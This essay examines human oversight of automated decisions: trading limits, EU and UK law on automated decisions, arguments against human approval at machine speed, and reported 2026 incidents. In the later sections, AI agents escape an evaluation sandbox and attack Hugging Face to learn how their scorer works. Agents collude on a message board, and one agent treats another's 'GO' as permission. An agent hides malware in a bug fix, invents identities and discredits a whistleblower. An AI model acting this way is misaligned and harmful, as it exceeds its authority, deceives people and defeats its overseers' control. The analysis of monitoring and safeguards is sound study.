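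Knight's unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. If they grew evenly, a $100 million limit on exposure would have stopped SMARS after about 40 seconds. If the loss grew in proportion, it would have been about $7 million. Staff could then have looked for the fault with trading stopped, and a wrong guess would only have delayed them.

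Someone with authority has to choose the limit, because it determines how much of the owners' money the firm may lose. Knight had people who were accountable for its controls, but their signatures added little assurance. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the required annual certification without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed statements in a supporting report that contained a similar mistake. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

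Knight couldn't rely on anyone to undo the trades. By 2012 the exchanges were using the 30% threshold, so they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. In most of the others, Knight had traded at prices fairly close to normal, so each trade looked valid by itself and the people on the other side were entitled to keep their gains. Investigators worked out which server had failed and why only after Knight had lost the money.

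## The legal right to a decision by a person

Under European Union data protection law, a decision that a machine makes alone is a separate kind of decision, and organisations may rely on it only in limited cases, however accurate the machine is. Someone whose bank refuses a loan this way often has a right to have a person look at the decision, while a trader whose order runs into an automatic halt has no such right.

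### Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets Article 22 as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody complains, although the text reads like a right that someone has to claim.

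An organisation may still leave such a decision to a program in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply if an employee decides the case before the outcome takes effect. When a program decides it under an exception, an employee has to review the decision afterwards only if the person asks.

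Under EU guidelines from 2018, a company can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". The guidelines require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Under a further passage, quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a decision isn't solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. The Dutch regulator's guidance also rejects rubber-stamping, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026).

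The passage about other factors resembles the test Alur and colleagues used to check whether emergency doctors relied on anything beyond the recorded data. That test also measured whether the extra information helped, which the guidelines don't do. A bail judge who detains people because they have no telephone is considering another factor, whether or not it improves the judge's decisions.

### A credit score as a decision

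The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to list the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its business partners, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

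The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so it met the second condition. For the third, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays a "determining role" in lending, producing it is already a decision under Article 22.

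This reasoning makes it unnecessary to examine how the loan officer works, because the judges placed the decision at an earlier stage, when SCHUFA produced the score without a person involved. They did so mainly to stop two companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

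As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. That finding doesn't show that loan officers are careless, because a bank that investigated every low-scoring applicant and nearly always found the score was right would have the same refusal rate as one that never investigated. But the applicant needed to know why she had scored badly, and even a conscientious loan officer couldn't have told her.

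The judgment gives no percentage at which a score counts as determining the decision. The bail judges who overrode 54% of recommendations to detain were clearly not letting the score determine theirs. A lender that departed from a low score in one case in ten would be much harder to classify.

### The two reviewers at Uber

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had directly considered the reviewers' role eight months earlier. In three judgments of 4 April 2023, it ruled on information requests by London-based drivers who worked through the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to Metikoš, the drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* reports that Ola's drivers also asked about an "earning profile".

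The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The appeal judges held that this right covers only decisions under Article 22. Uber therefore had to explain why it had closed a driver's account only if no person had really made that decision.

Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialist team then investigated under internal protocols, and two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to be more open about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

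The appeal court reached the opposite conclusion about Uber's team. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. The district court had accepted Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers could make a difference, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had.

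Requiring two people to agree adds little protection if the second employee just goes along with the first. Uber could have made a better case by reporting how often the team cleared flagged drivers and how often the flags were wrong.

The court granted most of the requests but refused one driver's. The companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weights, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. Trade secrets couldn't justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

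Metikoš welcomes the duty to explain but criticises its limits. If a competent employee makes the final decision, the driver may lose the right to an explanation even though the process was mostly automated. The Austrian regulator took a broader view in 2020 and granted a request about a process that wasn't fully automated. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed this gap for cases where a score largely determines the outcome.

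### Decisions with no reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. This is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or blocked them for low ratings.

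Uber is appealing the fine. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. If the regulator is right about the facts, this case is simpler than the Amsterdam case, because nobody has to judge how good the reviewers were.

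In a collective claim, WIE International goes further and argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. A person could hardly approve each fare while a passenger waits. But someone could hear a complaint from a driver who believes the software has underpaid her for months, and someone has to decide what the pricing rule should be.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

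The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches human review as a matter of product design. Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. High-risk uses include credit scoring and many decisions about hiring and managing workers. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
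- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system,
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a stricter test than whether anyone took part in the decision.

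The provision on automation bias is probably the weakest, because reviewers can be aware of the bias and still have it. Solove and Matsumi's *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* cites an experiment in which participants received the warnings about a criminal risk score that Wisconsin's supreme court requires judges to receive. The warnings had no significant effect on their decisions. The paper also cites research suggesting that over-reliance affects experts about as much as novices and that training does little to reduce it.

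Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Confirming it separately makes the second person less likely to copy the first.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

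Article 86 of the final Act also gives people the right to ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in many high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, even when a person made the final decision. Metikoš had found this right missing from the original proposal.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

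The British test is worded like the European guidelines, but failing it has different consequences. In the EU, a significant decision without a real human contribution is unlawful unless an exception applies. Britain now generally allows such decisions, although it still tightly restricts those based on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender can therefore openly automate its refusals and have staff review those that applicants contest.

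As Green notes, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in 2020 guidance that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. The guidance predates the Act, but the same reasoning fits the Act's wording.

The EU may move in a similar direction. Rijo reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed restructuring Article 22. The proposed text would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

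### Do machines decide in a different way?

Part of the case for these laws rests on the claim that human and machine decisions differ in kind. The law scholars Solove and Matsumi argue that machines "decide fundamentally differently". They reject the assumption, common among people who point to human bias, that a machine does the same job with less bias.

Part of their argument is that an algorithm needs data in a form it can process, so grades and test scores can crowd out whatever is hard to measure about an applicant. This has become less convincing, because a language model can read her essay and references along with her grades. It may read them badly, but it doesn't need them converted to scores first.

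Solove and Matsumi's argument about values is stronger. Whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends partly on what punishment is for, so there may be no correct answer to measure accuracy against. An algorithm can estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but not how much that chance should count. As with bail, a legislature could set the weight for everyone, but they would probably object that a good decision sometimes requires an exception that a fixed weight doesn't allow.

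Another argument for human decisions is that they vary. If a hundred loan officers have different prejudices, an applicant rejected by one bank can try another. If all the banks rely on the same flawed score, they will all reject her. This is a good reason to worry about credit agencies like SCHUFA, but it would apply equally to a hundred banks that followed one manager's instructions. Using several independent programs could restore some of the variety.

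Solove and Matsumi's claim about emotion is harder to assess. They say that algorithms neither feel nor understand emotions, and that emotions can improve moral decisions by making people aware of what matters. Like Smith's account of judgement, this describes how a decision is made. It doesn't establish whether a program that doesn't care could reach the same decisions, or whether the person affected has a reason to want a decision-maker who cares.

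### Huq's doubts about a human right

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right of this kind. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026) places him among those who answer each complaint about machines by pointing out that people have the same fault. A judge's mind is also a black box, judges can be biased, and officials can treat people without respect. On this view, the complaints support a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

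Solove and Matsumi quote Huq's view that machines are "not presently appropriate for decisions with ethical or normative components". The word "presently" matters because Huq would reconsider as machines improved, whereas Solove and Matsumi suspect that algorithms may never be able to weigh the moral considerations involved.

Cox thinks that both sides overlook *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when the facts are clear. In an invented bail case, a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that public safety should come first, which would make releasing the defendant a small mistake, with a severity of 1. She thinks there is a 40% chance that liberty should come first, which would make detaining him a serious wrong, with a severity of 10. The expected severity is 0.6 for release and 4 for detention, so she releases him.

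The judge will probably write that liberty comes first, although she thinks this is more likely false than true. So even an honest and sensible judge may give an explanation that doesn't match how she decided. If the objection to machines is that their stated reasons may not be their real ones, it applies to her too.

But the example is also a problem for people who want the better decision. If engineers build a program around the more likely view, it will detain the defendant, because it ignores how much worse the other mistake would be. They could program it to weigh both views, as the judge did, but then somebody has to supply the 60%, the 40% and a measure of how bad each mistake would be. Cox argues that people often can't specify in advance what a better decision would be. That makes it risky to fix an objective in a machine, but it doesn't show that each judge should resolve the uncertainty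 alone.

### A judge who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should also be vulnerable to judgement. Their argument would hold even if machines made better decisions by every measure. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day stand trial for theft before other jurors. A program can't be imprisoned or lose a home, even if it can predict how prison would affect someone else.

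The main argument for having judges who could themselves be defendants is that this role reversal is part of how equals govern one another, because nobody then holds a power over others that could never apply to them. Whether such judges are more careful matters less to this argument. Of all the arguments for a human decision, it comes closest to showing a difference in kind, because no improvement in accuracy would put a program in the defendant's position.

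In practice, though, the roles often aren't reversible. A well-paid judge is unlikely ever to wait in a cell because she can't afford bail, and an Uber employee who closes drivers' accounts may never drive for Uber. Legislators who write a sentencing rule also have to live under it, so they could satisfy the principle even if a program applies the rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that applying a general rule to a particular person is itself an exercise of power. That is true, but it is less clear that this step matters enough to justify more wrongful convictions.

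### When the rules assume too much of people

Green thinks most oversight rules don't achieve their own aims. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". All of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Green concludes from the research that people can't do this reliably, and the evidence on bail judges largely supports him.

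His second objection is that oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to disregard them, though the Wisconsin court acknowledged that the score in its case was imperfect. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, cited their workers' discretion as part of their defense of an algorithm that screens reports of child neglect. If people rarely use that discretion well, it can't make up for an algorithm's faults, but a court or the public may still believe because of it that those faults have been dealt with.

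A further weakness of the right to human intervention after an automated decision is that people have to ask for it. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 100 loans. If 20 applicants request a review and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, 90 wrong refusals remain.

Green's evidence is mixed. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also wrote that, by the letter of the law, any nominal human involvement would be enough to avoid rules like Article 22. A year later, the Amsterdam appeal court refused to let Uber avoid the rule this way. The ruling only partly solves the problem, because proving that the reviews were symbolic took a lawsuit and an appeal, and most people who lose an account or a loan won't sue.

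He would require an agency to publish evidence that a proposed algorithm is suitable and that human oversight of it works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He doesn't recommend removing people and leaving the algorithms to decide. These requirements would expose a bad algorithm before it harmed anyone. But they offer little to the person who says that the agency has misunderstood her case, since the public would approve the system long before she encountered it.

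### Who takes the blame

Oversight rules can also put the overseer in what Elish, in a 2019 article, called a moral crumple zone. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. The pilots weren't solely responsible for the situation in which they made those mistakes.

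A loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends could end up in a similar position. The GDPR offers some protection because its duties fall on the organisation. The Dutch regulator fined Uber, not its staff. The appeal court's reasoning also supports the reviewers. If they lacked the knowledge to change the outcome, the decision wasn't theirs, and holding them responsible for it would be unfair. None of this stops an employer from disciplining the person whose name is on the file.

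### A better decision or an owed one

There are two separate arguments for having a person decide. One is that the person's decision will be better. The other is that the organisation owes the affected individual a decision by a person, whether or not it is better. Similarly, an apology has to come from the person who did the harm, even if someone else might word it more gracefully.

If human review is meant to improve decisions, evidence should determine when to use it. This is mostly the purpose of review under Article 14, whose stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer who makes the results worse defeats that aim. If automated checks came to catch nearly all the errors that people catch, there would be less reason to require human review, at least for catching errors.

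The evidence from Article 22 is more mixed. The regulation's explanation of it mentions errors and discrimination, which better software could reduce. But the article also gives people the right to express their point of view to a human being, and lets them give up protection from automated decisions by explicit consent. These provisions make more sense if an organisation owes people a human decision. The authority involved differs from that of a developer who approves an agent's command, because the developer gives permission for her own files, whereas a loan applicant has a claim against someone else using a machine to decide about her.

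When the law entitles someone to a decision by a person, that decision may be less accurate than a program's. If a program wrongly refused 4% of good applicants for a loan and loan officers wrongly refused 6%, requiring an officer would add two wrong refusals per hundred good applicants. Some applicants would accept that risk to talk to a person, and others would prefer the program. A lender could avoid much of the conflict by letting the program approve loans and requiring an officer only for refusals, since few people who get a loan will complain that no person was involved.

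The officer would still have to listen to the applicant and be able to change the result. The bail judges had that power, but they generally decided before the hearing, so defendants had almost no chance to be heard.

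## The claim that people are unnecessary at machine speed

A network under attack by a program can't wait a day for a person's decision, as a loan applicant usually can. Some people who build and defend such systems now think that human approval of each step is useless or harmful. They have different reasons, but they all still leave some work for people.

### Competition, attention and delay

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers a proposal to let AI systems only give advice, with people approving and carrying out every action. He expects systems that act on their own to outcompete these advisory systems. He argues that they will become more intelligent, because they can make choices such as which data to learn from, and that they will be faster, because they don't have to wait for a person. He bases the argument about speed on Amdahl's law, which says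 that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

Suppose a program takes 60 seconds to decide and a person takes another 60 to approve the decision. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a later version needs only 1 second, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast. The temptation to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the program gets faster, even if the reviewer is as good as ever. Gwern adds that a firm may accept a program that is worse than a person in many ways if it is much faster or cheaper.

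Gwern also thinks that people eventually cause more errors than they correct. In "advanced chess", players may consult chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used a program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, he says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mostly before the game, by looking for new opening moves.

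The claim is a forecast about what companies and armies will choose, and Gwern doesn't claim the result will be safe. He accepts that unusual situations, laws and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the change.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, is more concerned with attention. In June 2026 he compared people who approve agents' actions to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but grow careless after weeks of false ones. They do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. This approval fatigue would occur even if the agent could wait a week for each answer.

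Brandwine wants whoever deploys an agent to answer for everything it does, including steps that nobody approved. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. Programs enforce fixed bans on destructive actions and limit each agent's permissions to what its task requires. Even so, an agent upgrading a database can fixate on deleting and recreating it, and may look for another way to do so if it lacks permission. Brandwine gets much better results by also telling the agent why the deletion would do harm. A person has to know that reason but can write it down before the agent starts.

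A 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes a narrower argument about cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. If a program can repair the flaw immediately but has to wait for a person's approval, an attacker may exploit the flaw first. If the reviewer can't properly assess the repair, the delay adds no safety.

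The essay still argues that people should make most defence decisions, including those about planning, logistics and personnel. It acknowledges that some reviewers catch errors and that their corrections can improve the system. Where review has become a formality, it proposes either slowing the system down until people can review its actions properly, or admitting that the system acts alone and holding its developers and commanders responsible.

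One of the paper's examples has little to do with speed. Microsoft hired American "digital escorts" to enter code changes for engineers in China who maintained US government systems. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to learn what the code did.

Emre Kazim, whose company sells tools for governing AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that human review can at best explain machine-speed failures after the damage is done. He would still have people set the rules, decide when a system must halt and take responsibility when it fails.

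### Where the argument fails

The part of these views that depends on speed comes down to three premises:

1. The action has to happen quickly, or it loses much of its value.
2. A person can't examine it properly in the time available.
3. A check that doesn't examine the action can't improve the outcome.

If all three premises are true, asking a person to approve the action only adds latency. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile is close to this situation. The third premise generally holds for an agent's commands, but it has exceptions. In trading, for example, a five-second pause can help even if no one examines anything during it.

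The first premise is false if the action can wait. The second is often false if someone can undo the action, because the reviewer can then step in any time before the damage becomes permanent, which may be days after the program acts.

If a person can limit the action in advance, people may still be necessary even when all three premises are true. A person can choose the limit without hurrying, and a program can enforce it at full speed. Gwern cites Knight Capital to show how hard it is for people to step in at trading speed, but an enforced limit on the firm's exposure would have prevented most of its loss.

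The Cipher Brief's example of a software repair shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose an attack is equally likely to begin at any moment, after an average wait of $T$. The chance that it begins during a review of length $r$ is

$$1-e^{-r/T}$$

For a review that takes one hour, this gives:

| Average time until an attack | Chance of an attack during the review |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.01% |
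| 1 month | 0.14% |
| 1 day | 4.1% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 1 minute | Almost 100% |

Now suppose that 2% of unreviewed repairs would do as much damage as an attack, and that the reviewer would catch them all. The hour is then worth spending if the average wait is a month, but not if it is a day. (The tracker records the first attack anywhere, so most networks would have longer than its figures suggest.)

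Even when an attack is likely within the hour, there are usually options besides installing the repair everywhere or waiting for a person to review it. A program could disconnect the vulnerable service until someone has reviewed the repair, or install the repair at once and keep the old version in case it fails. The argument against human approval is strongest when an action is both urgent and permanent, but most software repairs can be undone.

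The premises also concern one action at a time. An agent may take each step in a second but need several days to do serious harm, so people would have time to stop the series even if they could not review each step.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards it gives customers, in an environment meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. The agents got around those restrictions and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

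Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the program that scored their tests worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but feared the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained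 them nothing.

OpenAI's accounts show how many opportunities people had to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to one of the evaluations. They advise that it needn't stop. |
| 5–7 July | After agents overload an internal service, staff take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and block known weaknesses. Evaluations resume on 7 July. |
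| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to suspicious agent activity, and it starts stopping the evaluations. |
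| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |

The connection on 20 July was partly luck. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

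Nobody could have approved the attack's steps one by one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events, or about one every 15 seconds if spread evenly over three days. But the on-call staff received their alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. They had time to investigate and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but they let the evaluation continue.

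Neither speed nor inattention seems to explain that decision well. The agents' task was to attack software, so behaviour that looked like an attack may have seemed normal. Brandwine's warning about organisations getting used to small departures from the rules may fit better than his warning about fatigue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

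The agents also had a kind of approval step. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and ran the code. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's servers or the first agent's task, so it couldn't give permission. Other agents saw the same board and refused to take part, which shows that a model can recognise the boundary without a human reviewer, though hundreds of these agents crossed it.

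### What the monitors could have done

Automated checks would probably have helped. OpenAI already used programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also ran its coding agent's automated reviewer on records of the attack, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

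Both results come from the company that made the checks. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they may work less well against a different kind of attack. An earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it, which didn't happen in June.

OpenAI has therefore added monitors and changed how staff respond to alerts. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the June evaluation, which continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, would have stopped unless somebody could rule out a problem.

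Pausing an evaluation makes much better use of a slow reviewer. The evaluation can resume later with little harm, so the company doesn't need a quick and correct verdict to stay safe. It is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and it eventually wants programs to shut down severe cases by themselves. The person would then mainly decide when to restart.

At Hugging Face, language models sorting through security alerts helped detect the attack. Staff then closed the flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They used language models to reconstruct the attack from the recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

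An automated check also got in the defenders' way. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A human reviewer at the model's provider might have resolved this with a phone call. A provider could also verify defenders in advance, so that its automated check would already have this information in the next emergency.

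METR's investigation shows that people can lack the time for thorough review even when there is no emergency. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### The maintainer's refusal

Later that month, a person did stop an agent's attack on code that had to wait for approval. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber evaluation and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is unclear how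 far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malware into an open-source project. It had found a real project online whose name shared a keyword with the test's fictional scenario, according to Red Sky Alliance, and it spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* explains that the agent hid the malware behind a legitimate bug fix. It also researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented other identities to support its request.

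SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent tried to hide what it had done and used a second account to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the change.

The maintainer had to weigh a useful repair and some apparently independent support against a warning. Reasonable suspicion was enough to refuse the code, without proof that it was malicious, because the project would lose only a bug fix that somebody else could submit without the malware. The agent worked at machine speed, but its code could reach users only when the maintainer accepted it, and the change could wait as long as necessary. The first premise of the argument from speed was therefore false.

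A classifier could probably have made at least part of this judgement. A program can often find out whether a file installs malware by running it in isolation. AISI says a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. A program that examined only the code would also have ignored the fake supporters, much as Anthropic's classifier ignores an agent's explanations. But malware can behave harmlessly during testing, and this agent tried several versions.

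One refusal can't show how often maintainers would resist, and this one followed a warning. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance" instead of a reliable technical barrier. For a fair comparison, researchers could show the same request to many maintainers and several automated scanners, with and without the false endorsements. They would also need to include harmless requests from unknown contributors to measure false alarms.

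The agent's methods give some reason to use both human and automated reviewers. It invented people to persuade a person, and it planted hidden instructions to mislead other developers' AI coding tools. A fake colleague may not fool a scanner, and an instruction hidden in a file may not affect a maintainer, so the two reviewers' errors may be more independent here than in Anthropic's study of approval prompts. An attacker can try both methods, as this one did, but both would have to work to get past both reviewers.

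Even if scanners could catch all such malware, the maintainer would still have the authority to decide which changes the project accepts, or to let a program accept small repairs automatically.

AISI's staff noticed the attack much later than the maintainer's side did. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and they discovered it on 28 July through a general security alert. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Checking the rest took longer. The Record reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, which would take one person about 590 hours to read at ten seconds each. AISI combined automated scanning with expert analysis, and it is adding monitors that can block an action during a run.

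### What speed did to human decisions

The sceptics are right that, in both incidents, the agents took far too many steps for anyone to approve each one. A faster reviewer would have made little difference.

Other decisions, such as whether to allow internet access, had to be made before the agents started. AISI allowed it, and now says that it didn't reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. Its staff will have to justify such access each time in future. People who decide in advance have time to think but don't yet know what the agent will do, and both AISI and OpenAI misjudged how agents would use what they could reach.

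People who decide afterwards know much more, but they can repair only some of the damage. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild its machines, but those steps couldn't erase the agents' copies of its private code, and some private evaluation data had already gone into a public dataset.

Speed did not affect some of the most important decisions. OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, despite what the company called significant cost and delay. The competitive pressure Gwern describes was presumably still there, but so was the fear of disaster that he expects to counteract it.

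OpenAI also had time to decide whether to resume its evaluations on 7 July. One of its teams had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July response didn't know about it or understand its importance. A program with the same information could have made the same mistake faster.

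## Designing oversight of agents around what people add

How a company should involve people in an agent's work depends on what they contribute. Take an invented online shop whose agent handles complaints, with an employee who approves every refund it proposes. After a month, the manager reads the employee's decisions and the reasons for them:

| What the employee did | What she added | Better design |
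|---|---|---|
| Refused a refund because the return period had expired | A verdict that a program could reach | A rule blocks late refunds |
| Refused because the courier had phoned to say the parcel was on its way | A fact the agent lacked | The agent asks her, or the courier's system, where the parcel is |
| Passed on a $2,000 refund that exceeded her limit | Nothing, since she lacked the authority | The request goes straight to the manager |
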